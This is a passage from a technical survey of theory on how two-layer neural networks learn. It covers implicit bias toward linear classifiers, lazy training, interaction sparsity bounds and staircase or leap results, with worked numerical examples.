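Its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. A network with three neurons can instead compute

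f(x) = ½φ(x₁ + x₂) + ½φ(x₁ − x₂) − φ(−x₁).

This function also outputs 1.5 on the first three training points and −1.5 on the others, but its boundary is the bent line x₁ = −|x₂|/7. Masking distinguishes the two networks, and the table shows the calculation for the input (1, 1) with baselines of zero.

| Variables kept | Linear network | Bent network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
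| x₂ only | 0 | 0.25 |
| both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| interaction | 0 | −0.25 |

The linear network needs smaller weights for the same outputs. When each neuron splits its strength evenly between its two layers, the squared weights sum to 4 in the linear network and 4.83 in the bent one. Dividing the output of 1.5 by these sums gives a *normalised margin* of 0.375 for the linear network and 0.311 for the bent one.

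For any symmetric dataset, the network with the largest normalised margin is linear. Any network f can be made linear by replacing each neuron (a, w) with two neurons, (a, w)/√2 and (−a, −w)/√2. The sum of squared weights stays the same, and the new output is ½(f(x) − f(−x)), which is linear because the two neurons' bends cancel. If f has a margin of at least q on both x and −x, then the new network does too, so making a network linear never reduces its normalised margin.

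Earlier theorems don't guarantee that training finds the best margin. They cover only the late phase, after the network has fitted the data, and show that the weights approach a direction in which, roughly, small changes bring no first-order gain in normalised margin. With ordinary ReLU, where s = 0, the weights of the bent network above point in such a direction. Lyu and colleagues construct a similar example for every leaky slope by moving the outer points, so they had to analyse training from the start.

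### How the neurons line up

While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and every training example pulls on them with the same strength. The pull of each pair x and −x combines into a linear term, again because φ(z) − φ(−z) is linear. Each neuron then obeys

dw/dt = aλμ̄ and da/dt = λ(w·μ̄),

where μ̄ is the direction of the average of yx over the dataset, and λ is a constant growth rate. A neuron's component along μ̄ grows exponentially, while the components at right angles to it stay as they were.

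In the six-point example, the second coordinates cancel, so μ̄ = (1, 0) and λ = 0.375. Suppose a neuron starts with w = (0.001, 0.001) and a = 0.001. By time 12.3, the growing part has increased a hundredfold, so w = (0.1, 0.001) and a = 0.1. The angle between the neuron and the horizontal axis has fallen from 45 degrees to about half a degree before the network has learned to classify anything, since the neuron still contributes only about 0.01 to the output.

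Other neurons turn towards −μ̄ and acquire negative output weights. Each group then behaves like one large neuron, so the network follows nearly the same path as a two-neuron network. The argument fails if every neuron joins the same group, which happens with probability 2^(−(m−1)) for m neurons, or about 0.2 per cent for ten.

In the last phase, the two groups turn from ±μ̄ to ±w\*. Examples with small margins have the largest gradients in this phase, so the points nearest the boundary determine its final position. In the six-point example, μ̄ already equals w\*, so the groups don't turn any further. The proof must also show separately that the network stays near this solution forever, because showing that it matches the two-neuron network for any finite time is not enough.

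### How much depends on the assumptions

The recoloured birds satisfy one of the two data conditions, at least roughly, because a linear rule that subtracts the red values from the blue values and sums over the image would probably separate the classes. The other condition is symmetry. If pixel values are centred on zero, −x is the photographic negative of x, so the dataset would have to include a negative of every bird, labelled as background. The theorem also doesn't specify how small the starting weights must be.

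Lyu and colleagues also tested random points in 50 dimensions, without making the data symmetric. They trained a network with 100 neurons, initialized at a thousandth of the usual scale, on ten sets of 10 to 100 points. Its test error was always within 2.0 percentage points of the maximum-margin linear classifier's. But the network did better in eight of the ten cases, which suggests that it had not become exactly the same classifier.

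Without symmetry, the solution with the largest margin may be non-linear, and training can fail to find it. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three suitable points to a linearly separable dataset can make a network with small starting weights converge to ½φ(w\*·x), where w\* comes from the original data. One of the added points lies far out in the direction w\*. It makes neurons with positive output weights grow faster than other neurons, and they dominate the network if the starting weights are small enough. The resulting boundary is linear, even though a bent one would have a larger normalised margin.

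This network is a linear classifier only in the sense that its boundary is linear. Its output has a steeper slope on one side of the boundary than on the other, which makes the inputs interact. If the output is φ(x₁ + x₂) with s = 0.5, the input (2, −1) has an interaction of 1 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −0.5. A masking experiment would therefore show interactions, although the predicted class depends only on the sign of a weighted sum.

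### Stopping at the least-squares fit

In both of these theorems, the network fits every training example or could go on to do so. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that a network may stop before that point and never fit the noise in its data, however wide it is.

The task is regression, and each label is a linear function of the input plus noise, y = u·x + noise. The network has two layers, ordinary ReLU activations and no bias terms, and it learns by gradient flow on the squared error. The starting weights are small, and each neuron's output weight is at least twice as large as the length of its input weights.

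The input distribution must be continuous and symmetric around zero, with a covariance matrix close to the identity and few extreme values. The most artificial assumption is that no input lies too close to the plane u·x = 0, where the noise-free label is zero. Gaussian inputs violate this assumption.

Given at least a constant times d³ log d samples, the network converges with high probability to

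h(x) = ReLU(u₊·x) − ReLU(−u₋·x)

for every x in the range of the input distribution. Here u₊ is the ordinary least-squares fit to the samples with u·x ≥ 0, and u₋ is the fit to the remaining samples. If the two fits were identical, h would be exactly linear. In practice they differ by sampling error, which leaves a slight bend. With five inputs of unit variance, noise of unit variance and 5,000 samples, the typical distance between u₊ and u₋ is only about 0.06.

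This happens because, while the output is near zero at the start of training, the gradient on a neuron's input weights w is proportional to the average of yx, with samples that don't activate the neuron counted as zero. With few samples, this average depends strongly on which ones activate the neuron, so neurons can settle in many different directions. With many samples, it approaches its expected value. For a linear rule with weights u and symmetric inputs, that value is ½Σu for every direction w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Neurons with positive output weights therefore all turn towards Σu, and those with negative output weights turn towards −Σu.

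The neurons in each group then grow together until they reach the least-squares fit for the samples on their side. No neuron points in any other direction, so none can fit an individual noisy sample by bending the function there. The network has reached a local minimum, and gradient flow cannot get from there to the other weights that would fit the training data perfectly.

Boursier and Flammarion tested the prediction on a network with five Gaussian inputs, 10,000 neurons and 60,000 weights. The network fitted its training data exactly until the dataset reached around 3,000 samples. The share of neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the least-squares direction, ignoring sign, rose from 31 per cent with 500 samples to 91 per cent with 5,000. A few neurons remained unaligned and fitted some individual points, so the test loss was slightly higher than that of least squares. The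 proof therefore seems to depend on the gap in the data more than the result does.

The same network can thus memorise noise or become nearly linear, depending on the number of samples. The linear outcome is correct in this task because the underlying rule is linear. Boursier and Flammarion ran additional experiments in which a more complex network generated the labels. With enough samples, the trained network again did not fit the noise, and instead approximated the function with the lowest test loss. Their mechanism explains why a network may stop at a simple rule that generated the data, but not why it would learn a linear rule when the data require a nonlinear one.

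Researchers have seen diffusion models, which generate images, shift from reproducing their training data to generalising as the dataset grows. Boursier and Flammarion consider it unclear whether this happens because neurons align early in training or because practical training uses a finite step size.

### Linear in the weights: the kernel regime

A network can also stay close to linear in its weights throughout training. If θ₀ are the starting weights and Δθ is the change during training, the output is then approximately

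f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·Δθ,

where f₀ is the untrained network and ∇f₀(x) lists how sensitive its output on x is to each weight. These sensitivities act as fixed features, and training only decides how much weight to give them. Researchers call this the *kernel regime*, because the neural tangent kernel then stays constant and determines how the network learns.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call it *lazy training* and trace it to the scale of the output. Take a model with one weight, f(x) = c(w² − 1)x, which starts at w = 1 and must learn a slope of 2. With c = 1, the weight must grow to 1.73, where the linear approximation 2c(w − 1) gives a slope of 1.46, which is 27 per cent too low. With c = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.00995, and the approximation gives 1.99. At a larger scale the weights move less, so the model's curvature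 in those weights matters less. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed training time and a starting output of zero, the gap between the model and its linear approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/c.

Width can have the same effect. In many common set-ups, a wider network needs a smaller change in each weight to produce the same change in its output. The proof by Hu and colleagues also uses the tangent kernel, but it requires only moderate width and allows for the network leaving the kernel regime later in training.

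Chizat and colleagues stress that the approximation is generally not linear in x. For a ReLU neuron a·ReLU(w·x), the sensitivity to the first input weight is a·x₁ when the neuron is active and zero otherwise, and whether it is active depends on all the inputs. Suppose a = 1, w = (1, 1), the input is (1, −2), and masking an input sets it to zero. The sensitivity is 0 with both inputs present, 1 with only x₂ masked, and 0 with only x₁ or both masked, so the interaction in this feature is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. A network in the kernel regime can therefore have interactions between its inputs, but only through features that its random starting weights fixed.

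Roughly the reverse happens in the networks that Lyu and colleagues studied. The neurons change direction completely during training, but the trained network has no interactions between inputs. Feature learning and interactions are separate properties, so measuring one does not establish the other.

### What it means for features not to move

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, made the distinction precise for fully connected networks of any depth as their width n goes to infinity. They considered a large family of rules for scaling the weights, starting values and step size with n, excluding rules that make the numbers inside the network blow up or never change its output. Under any remaining rule, either the activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish in the limit, or the network follows the kernel regime exactly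 in the limit, but not both.

The proof assumes that the activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, and that the number of training steps does not grow with the width. Some assumption about the activation function is necessary, because a linear network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer trains, changes its features while following a fixed kernel.

In the standard version of the kernel limit, a network can learn while its features barely change. Each of the n activations changes by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The last layer multiplies these changes by weights that are also of size 1/√n, so each product is about 1/n. Because the changes are correlated with the weights, the n products add up to a change of order 1 in the output.

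In the kernel limit, pretraining has no effect on transfer learning in the engineering sense. If someone keeps the trained features and fits a new last layer, the result depends only on the similarities between the features of different inputs, and these are the same as before training. Yang and Hu show that training the whole network afterwards does not change this. They also computed the limits for Word2Vec, a method that represents words as vectors. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, whereas a limit with feature learning separated the cities from the states.

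In the kernel limit, the tangent kernel does not depend on the particular random starting weights. Two networks in this limit therefore compute the same function if they start with an output of zero and train on the same data. All their interactions agree, and the overlap γ is 1 if both use the same cutoff. They would pass the test of whether interactions recur between networks without having learned any features.

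Experiments suggest that successful networks are usually not in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to imitate one with three, using 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. As they increased the size of the starting weights, the test loss rose until it matched that of the linear approximation. They also trained wide image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A ResNet reached 91.0 per cent test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7 per cent in the lazy regime, while a VGG-11 reached 89.7 per cent with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent in the lazy regime.

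Part of that gap reflects slow training. The lazy versions reached only 55.0 and 61.0 per cent on the training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to bad conditioning, which makes training extremely slow in some directions. They cite a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4 per cent. Yang and Hu's result likewise concerns the limit of infinite width, and they note that finite networks with standard settings do learn features.

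### Deeper networks, other data and other optimisers

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues and of Boursier and Flammarion apply to two-layer networks, while the bird classifiers had many layers. Hu and colleagues argue that deeper networks should have an early linear phase, but leave the full proof to future work. In a very wide, fully connected network, the tangent kernel for two inputs depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. When all lengths are similar and all angles are close to 90 degrees, the kernel's linear terms should dominate in deeper networks too.

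For convolutional networks, the proof that the kernel is close to linear covers only a single convolutional layer of infinite width, without pooling, applied to a one-dimensional signal. The filters must be longer than roughly the square root of the signal's length. A signal with 10,000 values would need filters more than about 100 values long, whereas image networks often use filters three pixels wide.

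Extending the analysis of small starting weights has proved harder. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes how neurons align in two-layer networks and says that generalisations to more layers "seem to be widely open". It treats the alignment as a bias towards sparse solutions, in which the neurons use only a few directions. This is a different kind of sparsity from having few salient interactions.

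Recent work has made more progress on other kinds of data. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) analyses two-layer networks whose training inputs are all perpendicular to one another. It claims to give the first theoretical account of how a network with non-linear activations builds up its solution in stages under gradient flow. Such data are almost the opposite of the large samples in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem. Boursier and Flammarion note that n perpendicular inputs give the neurons on the order of 2ⁿ directions to settle in, so the neurons need not gather into two groups. According to the 2026 paper, a theory of two-layer ReLU training for general data remains out of reach.

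*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a simulation of a single ReLU neuron trained on ten random samples in 50 dimensions, outside the conditions of its theorems. The neuron ended with the weights of the smallest linear model that exactly fits a subset of the samples, with any negative label in the subset counted as zero. Which samples were in the subset depended on the starting weights. In much higher dimensions, the neuron instead fits all samples with positive labels. Different training runs may therefore reach different nearly linear solutions, and the contributions in such a solution might transfer poorly between networks.

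*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient flow with spectral gradient flow, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, in two-layer networks without activation functions. Starting from small weights, gradient flow learns the components of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each takes a time proportional to 1/s, where s is now the strength of the component. Spectral gradient flow learns all components at once and at the same speed, so each takes a time proportional to √s and the weakest finish first. For two components with strengths of 4 and 1, gradient flow learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker, while spectral gradient flow takes twice as long for the stronger one. Such a network can learn only a linear map with either optimiser, but if training stops early, the optimiser affects which parts of that map it has learned.

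## Theory of which interactions are sparse and which can be learned

The theorems about linear classifiers describe networks whose inputs hardly interact. Of the theorems that allow for interactions, some give conditions under which only a few of the possible interactions are salient, and others establish which combinations of inputs gradient descent can find in a reasonable time.

### Three conditions for sparsity

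The first attempt to prove sparsity also came from Quanshi Zhang's group. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, consider a trained network and an input with n variables. Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked samples that keep exactly m variables, minus the output with everything masked. They assume three things:

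- *Limited order*: no interaction has more than M variables, where M is smaller than n.
- *Monotonicity*: ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the network is on average at least as confident when it sees more of the input.
- *Gradual loss*: for some constant p and all m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m).

The constant p limits how fast confidence can fall as variables are masked. If p = 1, a sample that keeps half of its variables must on average retain at least half of the output. For p = 1.5 the minimum is 35 per cent, and for p = 10 it is 0.1 per cent. In three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B), with ten maskable words per sentence, p ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5.

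Ren and colleagues defend the limit on order with the example of an interaction among 100 variables, which would disappear if any one of them were masked. They regard such a pattern as overfitting that networks seldom learn. They also found that high-order effects in the three language models were close to zero, but they did so by searching for sparse AND and OR effects after removing small deviations from the outputs as noise. Both steps tend to shrink high-order effects, so the result is weaker evidence for a condition on plain AND dividends.

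### From averages to a count

The proof starts from universal matching, by which the output on a masked sample is the sum of the interactions still fully present. If someone keeps m of n variables at random, a given set of k variables survives with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five of ten variables kept, that probability is 0.5 for a single variable, 0.22 for a pair and 0.004 for a set of five. Averaging over all choices gives

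ū(m) = Σ over k from 1 to M of [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] A(k),

where A(k) is the sum of all effects of order k.

Monotonicity and gradual loss keep each average between 0 and m^p ū(1). The averages give enough independent equations to solve for the M unknown sums A(k). Ren and colleagues conclude that each sum is at most on the order of n^(p+δ) ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

A sum can be small because large positive and negative effects cancel. To get from the sum to R(k), the number of salient interactions of order k, the proof therefore uses η(k), the sum of the effects of order k divided by the sum of their absolute values. Effects of +3 and −2, for example, give an η of 0.2. With a salience cutoff of τ,

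R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|).

On the language models, this bound averaged between 184 and 293 salient interactions per sentence, out of 1,024 possible sets. The actual averages were between 29 and 51.

The bound is less informative than it looks, because η(k) can only be calculated from the interactions themselves, and dividing A(k) by η(k) gives back the sum of their absolute effects. Once η(k) has been measured, the inequality only states how many effects can be large given that sum. For example, if absolute effects add up to 50, at most 100 of them can exceed 0.5.

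The correction δ is a more serious weakness, because it can be large even when all three conditions hold. Suppose there are ten variables, and the output is 1 if any of the first nine is present and 0 otherwise. No interaction involves all ten variables, so the order is limited to M = 9, the value that Ren and colleagues used in their experiments. The average output is 0 with no variables present, 0.9 with one, and 1 with two or more, which satisfies monotonicity, and gradual loss holds even with p = 0.16. But each of the 511 non-empty subsets of the nine variables has a dividend of 1 or −1. All dividends of the same order have the same sign, so cancellation does not explain the lack of sparsity. The theorem still holds here only because δ is about 2. To guarantee sparsity, the conditions would also have to keep δ small.

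### Monotonicity and smoothness

In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues allow OR interactions as well as AND interactions, so the nine-variable example needs only one effect. They also replace the three conditions with two criteria. Let v̄(k) be the average output with k variables kept, scaled so that it is 0 with everything masked and at most 1 for the intact input. Monotonicity now requires v̄(k) to rise with every additional variable. *Smoothness* requires that

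|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. In other words, the average gain from one more variable may change by at most C/n from one step to the next. For an additive function with a positive total, the gain is always the same, so C can be zero. In the nine-variable example the gain drops from 0.9 to 0.1, which would require a C of 8.

The upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

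U = M/(ηε).

Each order has two sums, one of its AND effects and one of its OR effects. M, which earlier stood for an order, is now the smallest possible total of the absolute values of these sums that reproduces every average v̄(k) to within ε. The tolerance ε is also the salience cutoff, and η is the share of the total effect that remains after effects of the same order cancel.

If the intact output is 1, M must be at least about 1, because the effects have to add up to the output. With M = 1 and a tolerance of 0.02, the bound is 133 salient interactions at the average η for language models (0.376) and 202 at the average for image classifiers (0.247). These limits are meaningful because ten variables have 2,048 candidate AND and OR effects. The bound rises to 500 at an η of 0.1, and Zhang and colleagues found η above 0.1 in more than 96.6 per cent of samples for language models and 86.9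 per cent for image classifiers.

The bound still depends on a measured quantity, η, which they did not derive from the two criteria. They estimated M by sampling rather than with a general formula. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 sequences of averages at random from those that meet the criteria, solved for M in each, and reported the 95th percentile. This is good evidence that a typical smooth, rising sequence needs only a small M. But trained networks may not produce such sequences with equal probability, and a small M is of little use where η is also small.

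Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, not to the network's architecture or the sparsity of its weights. The conditions apply to any architecture, but they describe the outputs of a particular trained network, which can change while the task stays the same. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several language models and tracked their interactions. Early in training, the models mainly lost high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects cancelled, and further training added similar ones. By the definition of η, losing these interactions should raise η and adding them should lower it. The bound for one model on one task would then depend on when training stopped.

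### Five cases in which sparsity fails

Ren and colleagues list five cases in which interactions may not be sparse: random noise in the output, high-order OR relations, outputs that depend only on how many variables are present, periodic outputs, and tasks that require every input. In calculations with ten variables, some of these cases are much less sparse than others.

Suppose each masked output contains independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in a dividend grows with its order, and for the dividend of all ten variables its standard deviation is √1,024 × σ = 32σ. The noise has little effect on the averages ū(m). For example, ū(5) averages over the 252 ways to keep five of ten variables, so its noise is only about σ/16. A network can therefore satisfy monotonicity and gradual loss and still have hundreds of spurious interactions. Ren and colleagues recommend estimating small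 deviations and removing them before computing the effects.

Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the sky if any of several patches is blue. This single OR relation turns into an AND term for every non-empty set of patches, which makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 terms for ten patches. They consider the detection of the sky a single concept, which one could subtract before explaining the rest of the output.

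An output that depends only on the number of variables present can still be sparse. If it equals that number, the only effects are those of the ten single variables. Ren and colleagues have in mind an output that is +1 when the number is odd and −1 when it is even. A single variable then has an effect of 1 − (−1) = 2, and a pair has an effect of −1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −4. The effects double in size with each added variable and alternate in sign, reaching −1,024 for all ten. Their absolute values add up to 59,048, although the output is always 1 or −1. Even here, a cutoff at 5 per cent of the largest effect's size would make the function look sparser than it is, because only the effects of the 386 sets of six or more variables exceed it.

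Whether a periodic output has sparse interactions depends on how far each variable moves the function along its cycle. Suppose the output is the sine of a sum to which each of ten variables adds θ if present and 0 if masked. The typical size of the effects changes by a factor of 2 sin(θ/2) with each order, so it grows if θ is more than a sixth of a period. At a quarter of a period, the joint effect of all ten variables is −32, although the output stays between −1 and 1. But if θ is 0.1 radians, the effects of pairs are about 1 per cent of those of single variables, and a 5 per cent cutoff leaves just the ten single-variable effects.

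Ren and colleagues trained a small network on a task that requires every input, deciding whether a sequence of ten binary digits has an odd or even number of ones. The network had three layers of 100 neurons and classified all 1,000 of its training sequences correctly. They found that p was between about 9.9 and 19.7. At these values, gradual loss allows the average output to fall to between 35 and 13 per cent of its intact value when one digit is masked, compared with 85 per cent at p = 1.5. They did not measure the number of salient interactions, and they tested the network only on sequences it had seen. The high p confirms that the network was sensitive to masking, but a network that had memorised its samples could be just as sensitive.

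### Parity and the choice of basis

Parity, or whether a number is odd or even, shows how much sparsity depends on the notation. It needs only one of the Fourier coefficients that the Berkeley group uses, because those coefficients are based on whether the number of masked variables is even or odd. The table counts the non-zero terms for four functions of ten variables, including the term for the empty set.

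| Output | Harsanyi dividends | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables present | 10 | 11 |
| 1 if all ten are present, else 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 if any is present, else 0 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| +1 if an odd number is present, else −1 | 1,024 | 1 |

Noise also affects the two notations differently. A Fourier coefficient is the average of all 1,024 outputs, each with a plus or minus sign, which reduces independent noise from σ to σ/32.

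Baseline values matter as much as the basis, as they did for the product of two inputs. The parity of ten digits, each coded as 1 or −1, is their product. For an input of ten 1s, a baseline of 0 gives one interaction and a baseline of −1 gives more than a thousand. The number of salient interactions therefore depends on the basis and the baselines as well as the network, and a claim that a network is sparse is incomplete without them.

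### Sparse samples outside the theory

The product of ten digits with a baseline of 0 is as sparse as a function can be, yet it violates both limited order and gradual loss, so neither condition is necessary for sparsity. Ren and colleagues found that monotonicity was not necessary either in their language models. They took the first 1,000 passages of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and used ten meaningful words from each as input variables.

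| Model | Samples with monotonicity | Salient interactions with monotonicity | Salient interactions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 29.06 | 42.67 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.71 | 79.71 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.16 | 65.94 |

Samples that broke monotonicity had on average about 50 to 120 per cent more salient interactions than samples that satisfied it, but these were still a small fraction of the 1,024 possible sets. The number of salient interactions varied widely between sentences. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the standard deviation among samples that satisfied monotonicity was 52.46, nearly twice the mean.

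Ren and colleagues suggest that monotonicity fails where the model has not been trained enough on very diverse sentences. They excluded sentences for which the model predicted a word such as "the" or had low confidence. They measured confidence as the output on the full sentence minus the output with all ten words masked. Confidence that rises a lot overall is more likely to rise at every step, so monotonicity is probably less common among ordinary predictions than the table suggests.

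A linear function satisfies all the conditions of these theorems, so a proof of sparsity cannot rule out a collapse to a linear model. For example, an additive function of ten variables with a positive total has a highest order of 1, and its ū(m) rises in proportion to m, so gradual loss holds with p exactly 1. The function also meets the 2026 criteria, with the smallest possible C. Ren and colleagues found values of p in language models of around 0.9 to 1.5, close to the value for a linear function. The models were not necessarily linear, since interactions with opposite signs can leave the averages unchanged.

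### Lower-order terms as stepping stones

Whether a network learns any interactions also depends on what gradient descent can find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied this for inputs with d coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The target depends on only a few unknown coordinates. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent, with fresh random samples at every step.

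Two targets with the same relevant coordinates can differ greatly in difficulty:

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and g(x) = x₁x₂x₃.

Any method that relies on fixed features, including a network in the kernel regime, needs on the order of d³ samples to learn either f or g. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained in the ordinary non-linear way can learn f from a number of samples proportional to d. A number proportional to d is not enough to learn g.

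The reason lies in the gradients. At the start, the network's output is close to zero, and the weight wᵢ of a neuron on coordinate i changes in proportion to

average of f(x) σ′(w·x) xᵢ,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Each weight starts at around 1/√d, which is practically zero when d is large. The slope is then nearly the same for every input, and the average differs from zero only if the target contains xᵢ by itself. In f, this is true of x₁ alone, so only w₁ grows.

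Once w₁ has grown, the slope varies with x₁. It is approximately σ′(0) + σ″(0)w₁x₁, and multiplying its second part by x₁x₂ and by x₂ gives σ″(0)w₁, because x₁² and x₂² are always 1. The term x₁x₂ now makes w₂ grow in proportion to w₁. By the same reasoning, x₁x₂x₃ makes w₃ grow in proportion to w₁w₂, so each term gives the network the coordinate it needs to detect the next one. If all constants equal 1, then after a short training time t, the weights are w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8. At t = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008.

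In g, no weight can grow independently of the others. The growth rate of each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, so w₁ grows in proportion to w₂w₃. With 10,000 inputs, each weight starts at about 0.01, so the initial growth rate is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for w₁ in f.

Abbe and colleagues generalise this with the *merged-staircase property*. A target written as a sum of products has this property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate to those already used. Both f and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ have it. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second product adds two coordinates at once.

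This last function is the closest the theory comes to a collapse. Coordinates 2 and 3 play identical roles in it, and if their weights start at exactly zero, neither can start to grow without the other. In the limit of many inputs, a network trained on a number of samples proportional to d can therefore learn at most the part that depends on x₁, which is linear. Each of the two terms accounts for half of the target's variance, so the network misses at least half of it. This collapse has a different cause from that of the recoloured birds, where colour was enough to fit every label. Here x₁ fits the target badly, but training stalls before it finds anything better.

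The merged-staircase property is necessary for learning from so few samples, but not quite sufficient. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has the property, but swapping coordinate 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 at the same time leaves it unchanged. The weights keep this symmetry, so the network cannot represent x₁x₃ without an equal amount of x₂x₃, which the target doesn't contain. Such exceptions require exact coincidences among the coefficients, so they have probability zero when the coefficients are chosen at random.

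The general theorem also makes an unrealistic assumption about the activation function, which must be a polynomial of degree 2^(8P) for a target with P relevant coordinates, or about 17 million when P = 3. For plain staircases such as f, a sufficiently smooth activation function is enough if its value and relevant derivatives at zero are nonzero. ReLU doesn't qualify because it has a corner at zero.

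### The cost of skipping steps

A network can learn targets without the staircase property if it trains for longer. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure a target's difficulty by its *leap*, the largest number of new coordinates the network has to find at once when the products come in the best possible order. They conjecture that a target with d inputs and leap L takes on the order of d^(L−1) training steps, with a minimum of d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives this estimate for 100 inputs.

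| Target | Leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |

A leap of 2 thus takes only a logarithmic factor more steps than a staircase, so the collapse on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ should be brief. Larger leaps take many more steps. Adding a term can make a target far easier to learn. In the last two rows, adding x₁x₂ reduces the estimate for the four-way product from a million steps to about a hundred.

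Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for certain targets with Gaussian inputs. They train the network's two layers one after the other with a modified form of gradient descent. In a simulation closer to ordinary practice, they trained both layers together in a 300-neuron network with 100 inputs. The target was made up of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The network learned x₁ in roughly d steps, the products of 5 and 9 coordinates in roughly d³ steps each, and the product of 14 in roughly d⁴. The error stayed almost constant between these events.

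On the first plateau, the network had learned a linear function that explains a quarter of the target's variance. Masking inputs at that point should reveal almost no interactions, and masking them after the next drop in error should reveal an interaction among five inputs. A plateau looks much like the end of training, so the loss curve alone would not show that the network would learn more. With d = 100, d³ is a million steps, so the network could seem for a long time to have settled on a linear solution.

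### Which interactions are easy to learn

The products in these theorems are Fourier terms, and their order can be very different from that of an AND interaction. For three coordinates coded as 1 and −1, the function that is 1 if all three equal 1 and 0 otherwise is

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8 = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)/8.

With a baseline of −1, an AND of three coordinates is a single third-order interaction. But its Fourier expansion contains every lower-order product, so its leap is 1 and each coordinate gives the network a signal from the start. The same is true of an AND of any number of coordinates. A high interaction order therefore does not by itself make a pattern hard to find, and the hard patterns are those like parity.

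The signal does weaken as the order of the interaction rises. In an AND of k coordinates, each single coordinate has a Fourier coefficient of 1/2^k, which is 0.125 for three coordinates and about 0.001 for ten. The leap describes how training time grows with the number of inputs and leaves out constant factors like these. A ten-way AND may therefore be easy by this measure but have too weak a signal to learn in practice, partly because only one random input in 1,024 satisfies it.

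*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) gives conditions under which transformers can learn an AND or OR of k inputs, either from worked examples or by reinforcement learning. These transformers use chain of thought, producing intermediate steps before the answer. Because those steps break the task into smaller ones, the result does not apply to networks that must compute the whole interaction in one pass, as in most of the masking experiments.

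*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the staircase idea to deeper networks. It studies hierarchical staircase functions, in which new terms build on earlier ones over several levels. Merged staircases of k inputs need only two of these levels. With a slightly changed definition, the class also includes targets with a bounded leap, as long as each new term builds on a limited number of earlier ones.

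The leap can also explain the order in which a small ReLU network learns. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) considers Gaussian inputs and a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons pointing in different directions. The direction halfway between them has a leap of 1 and produces a linear signal at random initialization. The direction that separates them has a leap of 2 and produces a smaller, quadratic signal. The network therefore learns in two stages, first the halfway direction and later the separating one.

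## Observations of networks during training and at scale

The results on leaps predict that a network learns a function in stages, starting with its simplest parts. Researchers look for such stages in ordinary networks by saving copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training and computing the interactions of each checkpoint on the same samples.

### Two phases of training

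Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, did this for several image classifiers, two small BERT models that classified sentences as positive or negative, and a classifier of 3D point clouds. They trained each network for 512 passes through its data. For each sample, they chose ten variables at random, such as ten patches of an early feature map, and added up the sizes of the salient AND and OR effects at each order.

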